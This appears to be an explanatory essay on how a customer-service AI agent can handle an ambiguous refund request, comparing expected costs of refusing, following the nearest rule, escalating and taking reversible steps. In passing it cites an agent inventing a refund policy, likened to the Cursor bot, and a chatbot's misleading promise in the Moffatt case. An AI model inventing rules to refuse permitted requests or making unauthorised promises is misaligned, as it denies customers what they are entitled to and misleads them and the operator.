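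Suppose the resident has bought a £900 battery kit online, and the fire authority then tells her she can't install it on her balcony. Twenty-eight days after delivery, she asks the shop's agent for a refund. The shop refunds unopened items within 30 days and opened items only if they are faulty. Her kit came in two boxes, and she has opened the one with the wall bracket but not the one with the battery. The policy does not specify whether a kit is one item or two.

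The agent must first check whether the law settles the matter. The CMA tells businesses to build customers' statutory rights into any agent that handles refunds, and those rights apply regardless of the shop's policy. Here the battery is not faulty and the customer's legal right to change her mind has expired, so the decision is up to the shop.

To compare the defaults, suppose there is a 70% chance that the returns manager would approve the refund. A wrong refusal costs the resident £500, because she could resell the kit for only £400. A wrong refund costs the shop £200, because it gets the kit back but can't sell it as new. Each day of waiting costs her £5, and the manager's time costs £10.

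If the agent refuses, the expected cost is 0.7 × £500, or £350. It could make things worse by saying "We don't refund part-opened kits", which would be an invented policy, like the Cursor bot's.

Following the nearest rule costs much less if the agent picks the rule on unopened items and pays, since 0.3 × £200 is £60. But the rule on opened items is about as close to this case, and following it means refusing, which costs £350.

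Escalating costs £30 if the manager takes four days, but the 30-day limit expires in two. If one in five such requests lapses before anyone reads it, the expected cost rises by 0.2 × 0.7 × £500, or £70.

The agent could also take only reversible steps. It could log the request as received on time, so that the deadline no longer matters, and ask her to keep both boxes. The shop loses nothing if the manager later refuses. But the agent has not asked anyone to decide, and if she has to chase the shop after two weeks, the wait and the manager's time cost £80.

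| Default | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Refuse | £350 |
| Follow the nearest rule (unopened items) | £60 |
| Follow the nearest rule (opened items) | £350 |
| Escalate while the deadline runs | £100 |
| Take only reversible steps | £80 |
| Log the request on time and escalate | £30 |

The best choice is to combine two of the defaults. But the operator has to authorise the agent to pause a deadline, because otherwise the agent would be inventing a rule about deadlines.

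Different figures would change the answer. Paying at once becomes cheaper than waiting if the manager is more than 85% likely to approve, or takes more than ten days to reply. It is also cheaper for small sums such as a £20 cable, where a wrong refund costs at most £20. The expected cost of paying is then no more than £6, which is less than the cost of the manager's time. An operator could let the agent approve refunds below a set amount and escalate the rest.

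An agent has more reason to escalate when it expects the same request many times. If 1,000 customers open the bracket box and the agent refunds them all, there is a 30% chance that the shop loses £200,000 on refunds its manager would have refused. An early ruling from the manager would settle the question for all of them.

Sometimes no reversible step is available. A passenger whose connection leaves in an hour can't wait four days, and she will miss it if the agent does nothing. For these cases the operator needs someone on call, or a spending limit within which the agent may decide in the customer's favour.

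A promise is not a reversible step either, even if no money moves. Moffatt bought tickets because of what a chatbot had written. While the resident waits, the agent should therefore avoid suggesting that she will get her money. It might write:

> We have not yet decided on your refund. Our returns policy does not specify whether a kit in two boxes counts as one item, so I have asked the returns manager, who will reply by Thursday. I have logged your request as made within the 30 days, so you will not miss the deadline while you wait. Please keep both boxes and leave the battery sealed.

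The manager should receive the request, both rules, the agent's reason for thinking neither settles the case, and the date the customer expects an answer by. If the manager has not replied by Thursday, the case should go to a second named person, and the clock should stay stopped.

If the manager approves the refund, the agent should record why. The reason might be that the battery, which makes up most of the kit's value, was still sealed. Without that detail, the agent might later refund a customer who had opened the battery and left the bracket in its box.
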